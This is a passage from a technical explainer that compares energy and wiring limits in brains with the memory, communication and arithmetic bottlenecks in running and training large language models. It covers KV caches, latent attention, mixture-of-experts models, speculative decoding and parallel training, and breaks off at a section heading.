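*Making BREAD* notes that white matter makes up about half of the human brain but uses less energy than grey matter. Myelin, a fatty insulation, covers many of its axons, and these insulated axons have few channels through which ions can leak. So the wiring may take up a larger share of the brain's space than of its energy.

The burden gets heavier in larger brains. Zhang and Sejnowski proposed that one power law relates white matter to grey matter across mammals. In 18 species of monkeys and apes, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found that

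white matter volume ∝ (grey matter volume)^1.18,

with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30 for the exponent. A brain with ten times the grey matter therefore has about fifteen times the white matter. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* also found white matter growing faster than grey across 14 primate species whose brains varied more than 350-fold in volume.

White matter would increase even more steeply if grey matter grew in proportion to the number of neurons and every neuron sent one long axon of fixed thickness across the brain. A brain with ten times the neurons would then have ten times as many axons, each about 2.15 times as long, and so 21.5 times as much white matter. That corresponds to an exponent of 4/3, just above the measured range. Larger primate brains therefore seem to have fewer long axons per neuron, or thinner or relatively shorter ones.

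The rate also differs between groups of animals, which counts against a universal law. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* reports that cortical volume rises as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. With ten times the neurons, a rodent cortex would be about 45 times as large, and a primate cortex only about 9 times. White matter also grows faster with the number of neurons in rodents than in primates, so the space that wiring needs depends heavily on how the brain is built, even among mammals.

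Grey matter is also full of wiring. *Cortical Composition Hierarchy Driven by Spine Proportion Economical Maximization* reports that axons and dendrites each fill about a third of it, whatever the size of the brain. Chklovskii and colleagues explained such proportions in terms of conduction delays, the time signals spend travelling. Thicker axons carry spikes faster, but they also push other components further apart, so the axons have to be longer.

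The best compromise follows from a short calculation. Let V be the volume of a piece of tissue and n the part of it that isn't wire, which stays fixed. The length of the wires grows as V^(1/3), so their volume, V − n, is proportional to d²V^(1/3), where d is their thickness. In a thin axon without myelin, speed grows as √d, so the delay is proportional to V^(1/3)/√d. Eliminating d gives

delay ∝ V^(5/12) ÷ (V − n)^(1/4).

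This is smallest when (V − n)/V = 3/5, meaning wire fills 60% of the tissue. The measured two-thirds is close, but the match isn't conclusive, because the same proportions also fit the rival principle that the cortex devotes as much of its volume as it efficiently can to spines, the tiny protrusions on dendrites that receive many of the synapses.

A signal can take longer to travel between distant parts of the brain than a neuron takes to respond to it. A spike travelling at one metre a second takes 100 milliseconds to go 10 centimetres, and at ten metres a second it takes 10 milliseconds. A neuron's voltage responds to its inputs within roughly 10 milliseconds. A larger brain could keep its delays short with thicker axons, but *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that beyond a certain size the fibres would need more space than the units that process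 information. A better design lets delays lengthen and connectivity fall slightly as the brain grows. This would probably make the brain slightly worse at processing information, but it would save space and energy.

### How much does a single neuron compute?

A neuron does more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold, so the brain's computation depends on its cells as well as its wiring. Dendrites have channels that respond to voltage, so inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over several. A model that Poirazi, Brannon and Mel published in 2003 treats a neuron as a two-layer network, in which each branch processes its own inputs and the cell body combines the results.

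Beniaguev, Segev and London modeled a single cortical neuron with a deep network, which is an artificial network with several layers between its input and output. They trained it to reproduce how a detailed computer simulation of the neuron responds to its inputs. One unit of an ordinary artificial network is much simpler, so counting a neuron as equal to one such unit probably understates what the neuron can do.

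It is harder to say by how much. The number of layers measures how difficult it is to imitate a neuron using one particular kind of part, and imitation can take far more computation than the original task. For example, predicting the voltage at every point in a circuit that adds two digits, moment by moment, would take much more calculation than adding the digits. Similarly, some of the detail in a neuron's response may make no difference to the neurons that receive its spikes. Converting the size of the imitating network into brain-equivalent FLOP/s therefore measures the computation needed to copy the cell, which is at best a rough upper bound on the cell's useful computation. The network also imitated a simulated neuron, so the result is only as accurate as the simulation's model of dendrites.

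Very little of whatever a neuron computes leaves the cell. In their 2020 version, Levy and Calvert estimated the information rate at somewhat more than 7 bits a second per neuron. By Lennie's estimate, the average neuron has 17,500 synapses, so it turns many incoming signals into a small amount of output.

### Computation that saves messages

Wu and colleagues, whose branched image-recognition networks passed fewer numbers between layers, also tested whether branches make a network more capable. Earlier studies had found that units with nonlinear branches could learn more than ordinary units. Wu and colleagues suspected that the advantage came from other features of those networks, such as fewer connections, so they compared networks with equal numbers of weights.

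A unit with K branches has K times as many input connections as an ordinary unit, so a layer must have √K times fewer units to keep the same number of weights. For example, a layer with 8 inputs and 8 ordinary units has 64 weights, and so does a layer with 4 inputs and 4 units that have four branches each. With sixteen branches per unit, the layer would have a quarter as many units as the ordinary one.

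The branches greatly reduced communication but added little learning ability. The branched networks did about as well as ordinary ones at three sizes, the largest with 16 times the weights of the standard version, as long as each layer had at least a quarter of the standard network's units. This held after Wu and colleagues removed 85% of the weights. They got similar results with other designs, including a speech-recognition network.

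Counting the numbers passed between layers leaves out the wire needed to carry each signal to its synapses, and with K branches each signal has √K times as many synapses to reach. Wu and colleagues estimated this wire for a simplified brain by scattering synapses at random and finding the shortest tree that joined all the synapses of one input neuron. The tree's length grows more slowly than the number of synapses n, as n^(1/2) on a flat sheet and n^(2/3) in a solid volume. A layer with fewer neurons and more synapses per neuron therefore needs less wire in total, by a factor of K^(1/4) on a sheet and K^(1/6) in a volume. Sixteen branches would cut the wire by half on a sheet and by 37% in a volume.

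These estimates are less reliable for brains than for chips. The networks passed on continuous numbers instead of spikes, and the simplified brain had randomly placed synapses, whereas real ones cluster near the cell. Wu and colleagues also left out the energy a biological neuron uses to gather signals, because they couldn't cleanly separate it from the energy used to compute. Levy and Calvert's ratio depends on that separation.

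A brain can also send fewer messages by leaving out what the receiver could have predicted. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 784 units on sequences of handwritten digits that counted from zero to nine and then started again at zero. Each unit received one pixel of the image. The network was trained only to keep the total input to each unit close to zero. It could not turn off the image, so it learned to predict the next digit and cancel it with inhibitory signals. About 17 of the units came to do the predicting. When Ali and colleagues disabled them, the network's predictions no longer improved as a sequence went on.

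In a second version, Ali and colleagues trained the network to minimize only the units' output, which represents spikes. Activity fell further, but strong inhibitory signals increased synaptic transmission so much that total energy use was higher. Preventing spikes saves energy only if the computation needed to prevent them uses less energy than the spikes would have.

### Does heavy spending show a bottleneck?

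Even a ratio of 35 would not make communication the bottleneck, since a well-designed brain would gain just as much from a little more energy for computation. Suppose that the brain's performance is f(c, p), where c is the energy it spends on communication and p the energy it spends on computation. At the best division of a fixed total,

∂f/∂c = ∂f/∂p,

whether that division is one to one or 35 to one.

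In the conduction-delay calculation, for example, delays are shortest when wire fills 60% of the tissue, but making the wire slightly thicker would not shorten them further, because the extra distance would cancel the extra speed.

Shares of energy use show where greater efficiency would save the most. If Levy and Calvert's ratio is right, the brain uses 35 joules on communication for every joule on computation. Sending the same messages with 10% less energy would then save 3.5 joules, while a similar improvement in computation would save 0.1. Communication matters more in this sense, but the ratio is not evidence that a brain with the same cells would do better by shifting energy from computation to communication.

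The argument changes if every message needs a fixed amount of computation. Extra energy for communication alone or computation alone would then achieve nothing, as at the corner of the roofline. The work on branches and prediction suggests that brains are less constrained than this, since local computation can replace some messages.

All of this assumes that evolution has come close to the best design, and there is some direct evidence that it has. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapses that relay signals from the eye to the thalamus, a hub deep in the brain. Larger postsynaptic currents would have carried more information, but currents of the natural size carried the most information per unit of energy.

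Lennie's results are also consistent with a shortage of energy. He calculated that, after meeting its other needs, the human cortex has enough energy for an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or 0.94 under the most generous assumptions. Raising the average to 1.8 would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If a strong signal is ten spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one cortical neuron in 300 can send one at any moment.

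Longer axons and more frequent spikes draw on the same energy supply. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* assumes, without measuring it, that the brain spends a quarter of its power, or 5 watts, on carrying spikes from cell bodies to synapses. At one spike every two seconds, this allows each neuron about 31 millimetres of axon. The calculation uses 10^12 neurons, around ten times too many. With a tenth as many, the same power would allow about 300 millimetres each. A brain whose neurons fired 100 times as often would need axons one-hundredth as long to use the same power.

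The brain's scarcest resource may therefore be energy, which wiring and cells both use. The best way to divide a fixed supply depends on how much energy each message and each step of computation takes. These amounts differ on a chip, so a machine that matched the brain could divide its energy quite differently.

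## What limits a trained language model when it runs?

The earlier worked example showed that the bottleneck in running a network depends on how many inputs the chip processes together. A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it writes an answer by predicting one token at a time.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. It has the whole prompt from the start, so it can fetch each weight once and use it for many tokens. During decode, the chip must produce the answer one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next.

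Tokens affect each other through an operation called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then averages their values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query better. Each layer has many heads, which do this in parallel with different learned weights.

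The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the computer stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recalculating them. Prefill creates this cache, and each decode step reads all of it and adds the new token's keys and values.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token (its active weights) and stores each in one byte. These weights fill half of the example chip's 200 GB of memory, and the chip needs 12.5 milliseconds to fetch them. It does two operations per weight for each token, which takes 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed.

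For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that arithmetic takes half a second, and attention adds some more. Fetching each weight once takes only 12.5 milliseconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck, as it is for any prompt longer than about 250 tokens.

In decode, the chip must fetch all the weights for every token. One user therefore gets at most 80 tokens a second, and the chip's utilization is again 0.4%. Writing 10,000 tokens takes at least 125 seconds, 250 times as long as reading a prompt of the same length.

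### How close real systems come to the limit

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed single-user decode on four NVIDIA GPUs, using models with 7 to 8 billion weights. With one of these models and a context (the text so far) of 2,048 tokens, the L4 reached about 81% of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated text less than four times as fast.

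Chen attributes the H100's gap to launch overhead, the time an ordinary processor takes to start each of the many small programs that make up a step. To test this, Chen recorded the sequence of programs once and had the GPU replay it. The H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%, so launch overhead matters more on fast GPUs. But the speedup raises the H100 from 27% of its limit to only about 34%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

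These tests used standard PyTorch software, and large serving systems already replay recorded programs in this way. A larger model would also probably come closer to the limit, because it has more weights to fetch for each program the processor starts. Still, the 80 tokens a second in the example is the most the chip could achieve, and it would probably run slower.

### Splitting the weights over several chips

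Eight chips can each hold an eighth of the weights and fetch their shares at the same time. A step would then take 1.56 milliseconds, allowing 640 tokens a second. The real speed is lower because the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer and wait for each other each time.

Chips running a language model exchange small messages. A link that carries 600 GB a second transmits 10,000 one-byte numbers in only 17 nanoseconds, but the delay before they arrive can be many times longer. Ma and Patterson (2026) therefore argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the latency of the links between chips matters more than their bandwidth. Both work at Google, and Patterson co-invented the roofline model.

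Ma and Patterson name memory bandwidth and interconnect latency as the main decode bottlenecks for ordinary language models. They add memory capacity for models that work with long texts or write long chains of reasoning. They name arithmetic only for diffusion models, which produce all of their output at once and then refine it. This is expert judgement rather than a new measurement, but the exception for diffusion models fits the explanation above, because a model that doesn't write one token at a time can use each fetched weight for many tokens.

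Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, put numbers on these limits. They studied only decode, which usually takes up most of the running time. (The company DeepSeek, they note, gives decode ten times as many machines as prefill.) Their model, LIMINAL, calculates the time for one step as

step time = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + synchronization delay.

The memory time is the combined size of the weights and all the KV caches divided by the chips' total bandwidth. To estimate the delay, Davies and colleagues assume the chips exchange results three times per layer. Each exchange takes 0.2 microseconds in a small group of chips and 1.5 microseconds in a group of more than 16. They also assume that software adds no delay and that chips can always fetch data at full bandwidth, which Chen's measurements show is optimistic.

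The table applies these delays to the example model, assuming that it has 100 layers. It leaves out the KV cache.

| Chips | Time to fetch weights | Synchronization delay | Tokens a second without delay | Tokens a second with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | none | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 ms | 0.06 ms | 640 | about 616 |
| 128 | 0.098 ms | 0.45 ms | 10,240 | about 1,830 |

With eight chips, memory bandwidth is still the bottleneck. With 128 chips, the delay takes up most of the step, and doubling the memory bandwidth of every chip would raise the speed by only about 10%. Both are limits on communication, but engineers would have to relax them in different ways.

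Davies and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama-3-405B, an open model with 405 billion weights. Their standard chip has half the example chip's memory bandwidth. Eight of these chips generate 86 tokens a second for one user, and 128 generate 776, so sixteen times as many chips make the model only nine times as fast. Under their assumptions, synchronization takes about 44% of each step on the larger system.

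They report that quadrupling the memory bandwidth would roughly triple the speed at which a user receives output, if 128 chips can exchange results in 0.2 microseconds. If the exchange takes 1.5 microseconds, their formula gives an increase of only about 70%. Arithmetic hardly affects the speed in either case, since the chips use at most 1% of their peak arithmetic rate.

### Serving many users at once

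All users share the same weights, so a chip can batch their requests and produce a token for each user in the same step. If the weights were all it had to fetch, the example chip could serve 250 users at 80 tokens a second each, or 20,000 in total, with the same memory traffic as for one user.

But every user has a separate KV cache. Singh (2026) calculates in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 328 kilobytes per token using two-byte numbers. Suppose the example model uses one-byte numbers and stores 160 kilobytes per token. A user with a context of 10,000 tokens then has a 1.6 GB cache.

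The chip takes 0.2 milliseconds to read that cache, but less than 0.06 milliseconds to do the user's share of the arithmetic. Each extra user therefore adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so arithmetic can't become the bottleneck however many users there are. For this model, this holds whenever users' contexts are longer than about 2,600 tokens.

The caches also have to fit in memory. The example chip has 100 GB left after storing the weights, and the table shows what happens when users' caches fill that space.

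| Context of each user (tokens) | Users that fit | Tokens a second for each | Total tokens a second | Total compared with a single user | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 625 | 32 | about 19,700 | 247 times | arithmetic |
| 10,000 | 62 | 40 | about 2,500 | 32 times | memory |
| 100,000 | 6 | 41 | about 245 | 3.5 times | memory |

Batching raises the chip's output almost 250-fold when contexts are short, but less than fourfold when they are a hundred times as long. More memory would raise output further by making room for more users, but at 10,000 tokens of context the chip could never produce more than 5,000 tokens a second, because it would spend all its time reading the users' caches.

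Real chips can run out of memory long before they serve enough users to balance arithmetic against fetching data. *FlashAccel* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, whose weights take up 64 GB of the H100's 80 GB. The remaining 16 GB holds the caches of only eight users with contexts of 8,000 tokens each. By Singh's calculation, the H100 would need about 295 users for arithmetic to take as long as fetching the weights alone.

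For Llama-3-70B, Singh also calculated the context length above which the chip spends more time fetching caches than weights. It is 427,000 tokens with one user, 13,400 with 32 users and 1,700 with 256. Adding users makes better use of the weights, but cache fetching then overtakes weight fetching at shorter context lengths.

At 128,000 tokens of context per user, Llama-3-70B performs 2.6 operations per byte read from memory when it serves one user, and at most 11.3 however many users it serves at once. NVIDIA's B200 would need 281 operations per byte to spend as much time computing as reading memory, so memory bandwidth limits the model's speed. Total output rises in proportion to the operations per byte, so serving more users at once can raise it at most 4.3-fold.

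The same calculation shows when compressing the cache is worthwhile. Storing each number in two bits instead of sixteen makes the cache eight times smaller. At 128,000 tokens of context, this would speed up generation for a single user by at most 25%, because the chip would still have to fetch the weights. For a batch of 32 users, it would make each step up to 4.8 times as fast.

These figures come from sizes and bandwidths, not from timing real systems. *SLIM* (2026), a study of how fast language models run on GPUs, notes that several other studies also suggest the KV cache is the main bottleneck for large batches. But it adds that researchers have done little work on the limits for large batches, compared with the well-established limit for small ones.

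### Latent attention

Designers have responded by changing attention so that models have less to store. In GPT-3, from 2020, every attention head has its own keys and values. A single user's cache takes 19.3 GB with a context of 4,096 tokens, according to Patel and Singh. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, goes further. The model compresses the keys and values of all heads in a layer into one short list of numbers and stores only that list. In DeepSeek-R1, all 128 heads share a list of 576 numbers.

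| Attention design | Model | Cache per token, two-byte numbers | Operations per byte of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values | GPT-3 | 4.7 MB | about 1 |
| Grouped-query | Llama-3-70B | 0.33 MB | 8 |
| Latent | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.07 MB | about 100 to 200 |

The figures for GPT-3 and DeepSeek-R1 come from *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks*, and those for Llama-3-70B come from Singh. Sharing reduces the cache. It also raises the arithmetic intensity, because the chip can use each number it fetches for every head that shares it.

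A compressed cache would save little time if the chip had to decompress every stored key before comparing it with the query. A change in the order of multiplication avoids this. If q is the query, c a compressed key and W the matrix that decompresses it, then

q · (Wc) = (Wᵀq) · c.

The chip can therefore transform the one new query and leave the thousands of stored keys compressed. Each comparison then takes four times as much arithmetic, because a compressed key has 512 numbers instead of the 128 in an ordinary head's key. The other 64 numbers in the compressed list record the token's position. But the chip reads about one thirty-second as much data, because 128 heads share one compressed list instead of each having separate keys.

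In simulations of a system with 32 B200s, this reordering made attention up to 103 times faster during decode but up to 2.2 times slower during prefill, when there are as many queries as keys and arithmetic is already the bottleneck. The best design can therefore differ between the two stages, even though both use the same weights.

Latent attention's intensity of 200 operations per byte is close to the B200's break-even point of 281. Singh concludes that decode with long contexts will stay memory-bound however little memory each stored number takes, but the proof covers grouped-query attention, in which few heads share each key. Davies and colleagues calculate that, for a batch of 32 users, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens lowers the arithmetic intensity of Llama-3-405B, which uses grouped-query attention, from 63 to 41 operations per byte. The same change raises the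 intensity of DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same latent attention as DeepSeek-R1, from 8 to 90.

### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3's low intensity at short contexts comes from another part of its design, the mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have 256 experts in each of these layers. A router, itself a small network, picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

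This helps a single user, because the chips need to fetch only the weights the current token uses. With one-byte weights, the example chip could fetch 37 GB in 4.6 milliseconds. But the system needs at least four such chips to hold the other experts, since the next token may use any of them.

The mixture-of-experts design makes it harder to keep the arithmetic units busy when a system serves many users at once. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert receives one in 32 of them. A system of example chips would therefore need a batch of 8,000 users, rather than 250, before the arithmetic on the experts took as long as fetching their weights.

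Latent attention makes batches of that size possible. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* estimates that 32 B200s running DeepSeek-R1 have room for 7,360 users with contexts of 8,192 tokens. The same GPUs have room for only 124 users of GPT-3, even though it has about a quarter as many weights. The break-even batch for DeepSeek-R1's experts on B200s is about 9,000, so the system nearly balances arithmetic and memory. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would free enough memory to reach the break-even batch.

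The bottleneck can then move to the links between chips. Each chip holds only some of the experts, so the system has to send every token's data to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. With a batch of 128 on each chip, one transfer takes about 18 microseconds over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections and 152 microseconds over slower InfiniBand ones. DeepSeek-R1 makes two transfers in each of 58 layers. If the chips do no other work during these transfers, each step takes about 2 milliseconds longer over NVLink and nearly 18 milliseconds longer over InfiniBand. The transfers are large enough for bandwidth to matter, unlike the small messages sent between chips when serving a single user.

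Uneven routing causes another delay, because chips that hold popular experts receive more work and the other chips have to wait for them. Davies and colleagues estimate that even if the router chose experts at random, the busiest expert in a batch of 64 tokens would get about three times the average number of tokens. Spreading the popular experts' work across several chips would help more than adding memory bandwidth.

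The case that these designs move the bottleneck is strong for the arithmetic intensity of attention, because that follows from the sizes of the matrices. The results for whole systems are less certain. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* obtained them mostly from a simulator, parts of which it checked against an H100 machine and published network timings. It reports up to twice as much output per GPU for DeepSeek-R1 as for Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with grouped-query attention. It also reports up to 41 times as much as for GPT-3, but that comparison is less fair because GPT-3 is much older and has an unusually large cache.

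LIMINAL also includes cases where arithmetic is the bottleneck, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches and short contexts. So the two analyses mostly disagree about which situations matter, not about how the hardware behaves. Memory and latency set the speed when there are only one or a few users, but arithmetic or the links between chips can become the limit when there are thousands of users and the cache is small enough.

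### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding can speed up output for a single user by using some of the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large target model checks all of the guesses in one pass. Checking is much like prefill, because the target model has all the guessed tokens at the start and can use each fetched weight for every one of them. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With a suitable rule for accepting guesses, the output has the same probabilities as if the target model had written it alone.

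Suppose that the draft model has 2 billion one-byte weights, guesses four tokens at a time, and has an 80% chance of getting each one accepted. The example chip needs 1 millisecond to draft the four tokens. The target model's pass still takes 12.5 milliseconds, because its arithmetic for five positions takes only 0.25 milliseconds. Each round then produces

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 tokens

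on average, so the user gets about 249 tokens a second instead of 80. The chip does more arithmetic per token, since it throws away some of the guesses, but it fetches the large model's weights less than a third as often.

Guessing tokens ahead slows generation when the chip has no spare arithmetic capacity. With 250 users and negligible caches, checking five positions for each user would take 62.5 milliseconds, and each would get about 53 tokens a second, compared with 80 without guessing.

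Speculative decoding also leaves the memory traffic of each pass largely unchanged. *NebulaSD* (2026), a system that runs draft and target models on separate groups of GPUs, reads the target model's weights and the existing KV cache on every pass and writes cache entries only for the new tokens. Reads far exceeded writes at every context length and batch size tested. Speculative decoding helps by reducing the number of passes, so its benefit depends on how often the draft model guesses correctly.

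### One fast copy or many slow ones

The speed at which one copy of a language model writes and the total output of many copies have different limits, and a company that serves the model has to trade speed against total output. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper for the research group Epoch AI, models this tradeoff by searching for the batch sizes and ways of dividing work among chips that give a single copy the highest speed at each cost per token.

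LIMINAL's results show how much the two measures can differ. The table gives the speed for a single user with a 4,000-token context, and the total output of 128 chips when as many users as possible share them. The number in brackets is the speed each user gets when sharing.

| Model | One user, 8 chips (tokens/s) | One user, 128 chips (tokens/s) | Total of 128 chips, 4,000-token contexts (tokens/s) | Total of 128 chips, 128,000-token contexts (tokens/s) |
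|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 486 | 2,100 | 822,000 (42) | 26,000 (42) |
| Llama-3-405B | 86 | 776 | 337,000 (28) | 16,000 (42) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 | 661 | 1,500,000 (17) | 112,000 (41) |

The figure of about 42 tokens a second recurs because the chips' memory is full. Each chip in LIMINAL has 96 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4×10^12 bytes a second, so reading all its memory once takes 24 milliseconds. Speeds well below 42 mean that something other than reading memory was the limit, which for Llama-3-405B with short contexts was arithmetic.

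DeepSeek-V3 has more weights than Llama-3-405B, but its small cache lets the system produce seven times as much text when contexts are long. LIMINAL probably underestimates DeepSeek-V3's speed for a single user, because it counts the time to read all 671 billion weights at every step, even when a lone user's token needs only 37 billion of them.

Adding the first few users barely slows the model for each one. For Llama-3-70B with short contexts, Davies and colleagues found that adding users until each one's speed fell from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second raised output per watt nearly thirtyfold. Adding more users until the memory is full gives much more total output, but each user's text then appears far more slowly.

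A company with 128 of the example chips could run the 100-billion-weight model as a single copy that writes about 1,830 tokens a second. It could instead run a separate copy on each chip and serve about 7,900 users with 10,000-token contexts at 40 tokens a second each. The total would be about 319,000 tokens a second, roughly 175 times as much. But a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would then take about four minutes instead of five and a half seconds. Adding more copies would not shorten it, because each token depends on the ones before.

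## What limits training spread over many chips?

During decode, a chip does little arithmetic for each weight it fetches, because it must finish one token before it can start the next. Training on existing text avoids this problem because every token is already available, so the system can process millions of them at once.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The chips run a batch of text through the model and calculate the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each next token. They then work back through the layers to calculate the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjust all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

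In training, the forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, as in inference. The backward pass takes four, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass. A chip that processes 4,000 tokens together does 8,000 operations for each weight it fetches in the forward pass, compared with 2 when it generates an answer for a single user, so reading from its own memory is seldom the bottleneck.

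Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and trains on 2 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, for getting the best model from a given amount of arithmetic. The run takes 1.2×10^24 operations, which would take one example chip about 24 years at 40% utilization. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results.

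### Four ways to divide the work

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to split up a training run, and large runs usually combine several of them.

| Method | What each chip or group of chips does | What crosses the network | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Runs a full copy of the model on part of the batch | Gradients for all the weights | Once per step |
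| Tensor parallelism | Holds a piece of every weight matrix | Partial results for every token | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Holds some of the layers | The list of numbers that represents each token | Wherever one chip's layers end and another's begin |
| Expert parallelism | Holds some of the experts | The same list, sent to the token's experts and back | In every mixture-of-experts layer |

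In data parallelism, each copy of the model (a replica) calculates a gradient from its own part of the batch, and every replica needs the average of these gradients. With one replica on each of N chips, adding up one number from every chip takes at least N − 1 messages, and sending the total to the other chips takes N − 1 more. Each chip therefore receives, on average, 2(N − 1)/N numbers for each number in its gradient, which approaches two as N grows.

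Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but can leave chips idle. If the whole batch went through ten groups of layers in one piece, only one group would be working at any time. Developers therefore cut the batch into smaller pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. With S groups and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each chip idle for a fraction

(S − 1) ÷ (S − 1 + m)

of the time. For ten groups, that is 90% with one piece and 18% with 40. Newer schedules can remove the gaps almost entirely by postponing the calculations that no other chip is waiting for. Cutting the batch very finely has a drawback, though, because the chip has to fetch its weights again for each piece.

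### A worked example

Suppose that 10,000 example chips train the model with 100 billion weights on batches of 16 million tokens. Each step takes 6 × 10^11 operations per token, or 9.6 × 10^18 for the whole batch. At 40% utilization, the chips together perform 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second, so computing a step takes 0.6 seconds.

The chips form 100 replicas of 100 chips each, and each chip holds a billion weights. A chip's gradients take up 2 GB at two bytes each, and the chip receives about 4 GB to average them with those of the other replicas. This takes 0.08 seconds over a link that carries 50 GB a second. The chips can do most of the averaging during the backward pass, because the gradients for the last layers are ready before those for the earlier ones.

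The 100 chips within each replica also have to exchange data with one another. Suppose the model has 100 layers and represents each token as a list of 10,000 numbers. Each replica is split into ten pipeline groups of ten chips, with tensor parallelism inside each group. The table uses Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, which treat a layer as two large matrix multiplications. The faster link is similar to those between neighbouring Ironwood chips.

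| Traffic | Received by each chip per step | Time at 50 GB/s | Time at 600 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients (data parallelism) | 4 GB | 0.08 s | 0.007 s |
| Partial results (tensor parallelism) | 115 GB | 2.3 s | 0.19 s |
| Token lists (pipeline parallelism) | 0.64 GB | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |

Over the slower link, the communication for tensor parallelism would take almost four times as long as the arithmetic. It is also hard to overlap with computation, since the next multiplication usually needs the result. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within small groups of chips with very fast links. For example, Falcon-180B, an open language model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 replicas, each with eight pipeline groups of eight chips.

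If the developer buys ten times as many chips and keeps the same batch, each of the 1,000 replicas has a tenth as much text to process, and computing a step takes 0.06 seconds. Each chip still has to receive 4 GB of gradients, which takes 0.08 seconds. Communication is now the limit, so the run can be at most 7.5 times as fast as before.

Whether exchanging gradients takes longer than the arithmetic depends on how many tokens each replica processes per step. The size of the model doesn't matter, because doubling the weights on a chip doubles both the gradients to exchange and the arithmetic to do. With these chips and links, the two times are equal at about 21,000 tokens per replica, so a batch of 16 million tokens can keep about 750 replicas busy.

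The developer could instead keep 100 replicas and give each one 1,000 chips. That cuts the gradients to 0.4 GB per chip. But with 100 chips sharing each matrix, every chip still receives about 50 GB of partial results. That is less than half as much as before, but each chip's arithmetic has fallen to a tenth. Even at 600 GB a second, receiving the partial results takes 0.08 seconds.

### Why larger batches help only up to a point

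With a batch of 160 million tokens, the 100,000 chips would again do 0.6 seconds of arithmetic per step. This speeds up training only if the model then needs fewer steps.

The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the training text. A larger batch reduces the noise, so the system can make a larger adjustment with confidence. Once the estimate is accurate, however, more tokens add little. The critical batch size is roughly where the returns start to diminish. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

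progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size).

At the critical batch size, a step makes half the maximum progress. With a batch ten times as large, a step makes 91% of the maximum, so ten times the work per step gives only 1.8 times the progress. Training at the larger size would take 45% fewer steps than training at the critical size, but 5.5 times as many tokens. *Power Lines* (2025), a study of batch sizes in language-model training, uses a definition that is equivalent under this formula: the minimum number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, divided by the minimum number of steps.

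*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that in OLMo, a family of open language models, the critical size is near zero when training begins, rises quickly and then levels off. The pattern was similar in models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training brought the smaller model to a slightly lower loss in 43% fewer steps.

The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training text. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that it is proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.47. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports the constant of proportionality as 17.75, while *Power Lines* reports it as 22.91. For 2 trillion tokens, these give a critical batch of about 11 million or 14 million tokens, so the 16 million in the worked example is slightly too large to be efficient. But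 the fit comes from a model with only 302 million weights, so it may not hold for large ones.

Under this rule, doubling the training text raises the critical batch by only about 39%, so the number of steps has to rise by about 44%. For the run to finish in the same time, each step has to be shorter.

### The latency floor

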